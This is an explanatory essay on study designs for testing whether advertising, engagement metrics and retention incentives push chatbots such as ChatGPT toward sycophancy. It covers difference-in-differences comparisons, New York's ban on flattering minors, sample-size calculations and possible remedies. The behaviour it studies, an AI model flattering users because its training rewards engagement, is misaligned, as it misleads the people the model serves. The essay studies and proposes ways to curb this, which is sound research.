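Suppose the rate of sycophancy, $Y$, rises from 20% to 26% on a free plan after ads are introduced, and from 18% to 21% on an ad-free plan over the same period. The estimated effect of advertising is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points.

This calculation removes the effects of any fixed difference between the plans and of anything that changes both rates equally. It works only if both rates would have risen by the same amount without advertising, an assumption called *parallel trends*. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without advertising, but they can check whether the two rates moved together before it began.

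### The arrival of advertising

OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan* announced seven more markets on 23 September, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* announced 26 more on 21 October. Ads appear on the Free and Go plans but not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场* (2026), which cites Reuters. Researchers could therefore compare countries that got ads at different times, or plans within one country.

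Both comparisons could miss the effect. OpenAI describes advertising as one part of a business that also sells subscriptions, enterprise products and API access. If the company trains one model for all of them, advertising could make that model more sycophantic for everyone. The groups with and without ads would then change equally, and the formula would give zero. A zero would rule out only changes specific to a country or plan, such as changes to the system prompt or to which model free users get.

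Comparing OpenAI with companies that carry no ads avoids this problem, but OpenAI would then be the only company in the comparison with ads. The effects of anything else it did that year would be mistaken for effects of advertising.

The parallel-trends assumption could also fail because OpenAI chooses where to launch ads, perhaps favouring countries where use is already growing. OpenAI could adjust the model before the ads arrive, which would contaminate the baseline. Some users may subscribe to avoid the ads, which would change who is on each plan. Researchers can avoid this last problem by sending the same test messages from their own accounts instead of studying real conversations.

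Outsiders can collect some of the data. Conlon and Schwardmann scraped answers from ChatGPT itself and also queried models through APIs. The flat trend they found since 2024 is a useful baseline for the market, but it doesn't show that the free and paid versions of ChatGPT moved in parallel.

### A law against flattering children

A new law in New York is a change in the opposite direction because it makes flattery costly. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the governor signed it on 28 October and that it bans a dozen kinds of companion-chatbot behaviour toward under-18s. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists among the banned features outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". An earlier version of the bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), set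 civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, exempted businesses' internal systems, and covered only users in New York.

Researchers could compare replies to teenagers' accounts in New York with those in other states, before and after 1 January. Replies to adults' accounts in the same states would provide a further check.

If sycophancy toward New York's teenagers falls within weeks and the answers stay accurate and friendly, companies already had adequate methods but lacked a reason to use them. If companies block teenagers or give them a much colder chatbot, inadequate methods are a more likely explanation, although companies may block a small group because that is cheaper than retraining a model.

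This comparison has weaknesses too. A company may apply the same changes in every state, which would again produce a difference of zero. Companies have known about the law since October, so a baseline from December may come too late. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must also use several methods to check ages, which could change who counts as a minor. The other states are affected too, since California passed its own law on chatbots and children in September and eight states sued OpenAI in October. The New York law also bans emotional appeals and claims of a personal relationship, so sycophancy might fall only because the chatbot became less companionable.

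### Business and consumer versions

Researchers can also send the same messages to one model through a consumer app and through the API. If both versions use the same model, they have the same training, so any difference in sycophancy comes from system prompts, memory and other product features. Researchers could find which features produce the difference by adding them to the API version one at a time.

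This comparison will understate the incentive's total effect because it excludes effects during training. The gap may also have causes other than the incentive, and in Kirgis and colleagues' tests its direction differed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

### How many conversations are enough

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in sycophancy from 10% to 12%. They want an 80% chance of finding it if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. The number of independent conversations they need in each group is

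$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.12 \times 0.88\big]}{(0.12 - 0.10)^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A difference-in-differences estimate is noisier because it combines four measured rates, so detecting the same 2-point effect takes about 7,400 conversations in each of the four groups, or nearly four times as many in total. Detecting a 2-point interaction in the factorial experiment takes the same number.

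Conversations with the same person or about the same question are not independent. If each user contributes ten conversations and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,800 becomes about 7,300. In their test of heart reactions, Han and colleagues treated each of the million prompts per group as independent and got a p-value of 0.034 for the 9.7% increase. Many prompts presumably came from the same people, so the evidence for that increase is weaker than the p-value suggests, though their 28% increase is much more secure.

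Thousands of conversations with one trained model also show only how that model behaves. Two models trained with the same recipe can differ by chance, for instance because they saw the data in a different order. If the standard deviation across repeated training runs is about one point, researchers need about six runs per recipe to detect a 2-point difference, however many conversations they collect. The factorial experiment would then take 36 runs. That is feasible with small models, since Blank and colleagues trained 15 for one part of their study.

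Measuring retention requires more people. If 50% of customers are normally still active after several months, detecting a rise to 51% takes about 39,000 customers per group. Recruiting that many would be easy for a large AI company but not for an academic team.

### What companies know and outsiders don't

The most valuable missing evidence is an A/B test that changes only sycophancy and follows customers for months. Companies do run related tests. Nie and colleagues report week-long A/B tests of eight successive Meta models, seven of which increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. If Meta kept these models, it could score them for sycophancy and check whether the more sycophantic ones retained more users. The results would be suggestive at best, because there are only eight models and they differ in many ways. A new randomised test would be much better.

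Companies also know how much weight they gave each reward. Han and colleagues, unusually, published theirs. They used 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and varied the weight on hearts. A dated record of such weights would show whether a company relied more on user feedback when competition increased. Outsiders would also need to know how much each score varies, because a large weight on a score that hardly varies has little effect.

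Comparing each launched model with the candidates rejected for the same update would help isolate the effect of launch decisions. Suppose ten candidates for an update are sycophantic 20% of the time on average, and the company launches one with a rate of 24%, so that selection adds 4 points. In a single launch this could be chance, but a similar gap across many launches would mean that the company's selection process favours sycophancy. The company could then repeat its choices without the engagement metrics and see whether the gap disappears.

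Outside access to company data has a few precedents. Levy reports that California's September law requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them, and submit to an independent audit. The auditor would not necessarily see retention data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer, because it lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. It covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the chatbot as one of these services. A company worried about trade secrets could let an auditor run an agreed analysis and publish only the estimated effects.

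### Which remedy each result would favour

| Result | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|
| Commercial assistants' text raises sycophancy under every reward | Better instruction data, and disclosure of which models wrote it |
| Rater preference adds much more than accuracy | Better-informed raters and corrected reward models |
| Return visits add much more than rater preference | Keeping retention out of rewards and launch decisions |
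| Sycophancy rises where advertising arrives | Limits on engagement targets, or a separation between advertising and model teams |
| Sycophancy falls quickly under New York's law, with little loss of quality | Extending liability to other users |
| Companies comply by blocking users or making the chatbot cold | Research on more selective training before wider rules |
| A candid version keeps its customers | Launch tests and published comparisons, with little need for penalties |
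| A candid version loses customers | Rules that bind all competitors at once |

Several of these results could be true at once. In the invented factorial table, a developer could cut the rate from 56% to 25% by replacing the assistant-written instruction answers, or to 30% by switching from return visits to accuracy. Doing both would cut it to 10%. With effects like these, the developer should start with the cheaper change, even if the other cause is somewhat stronger.
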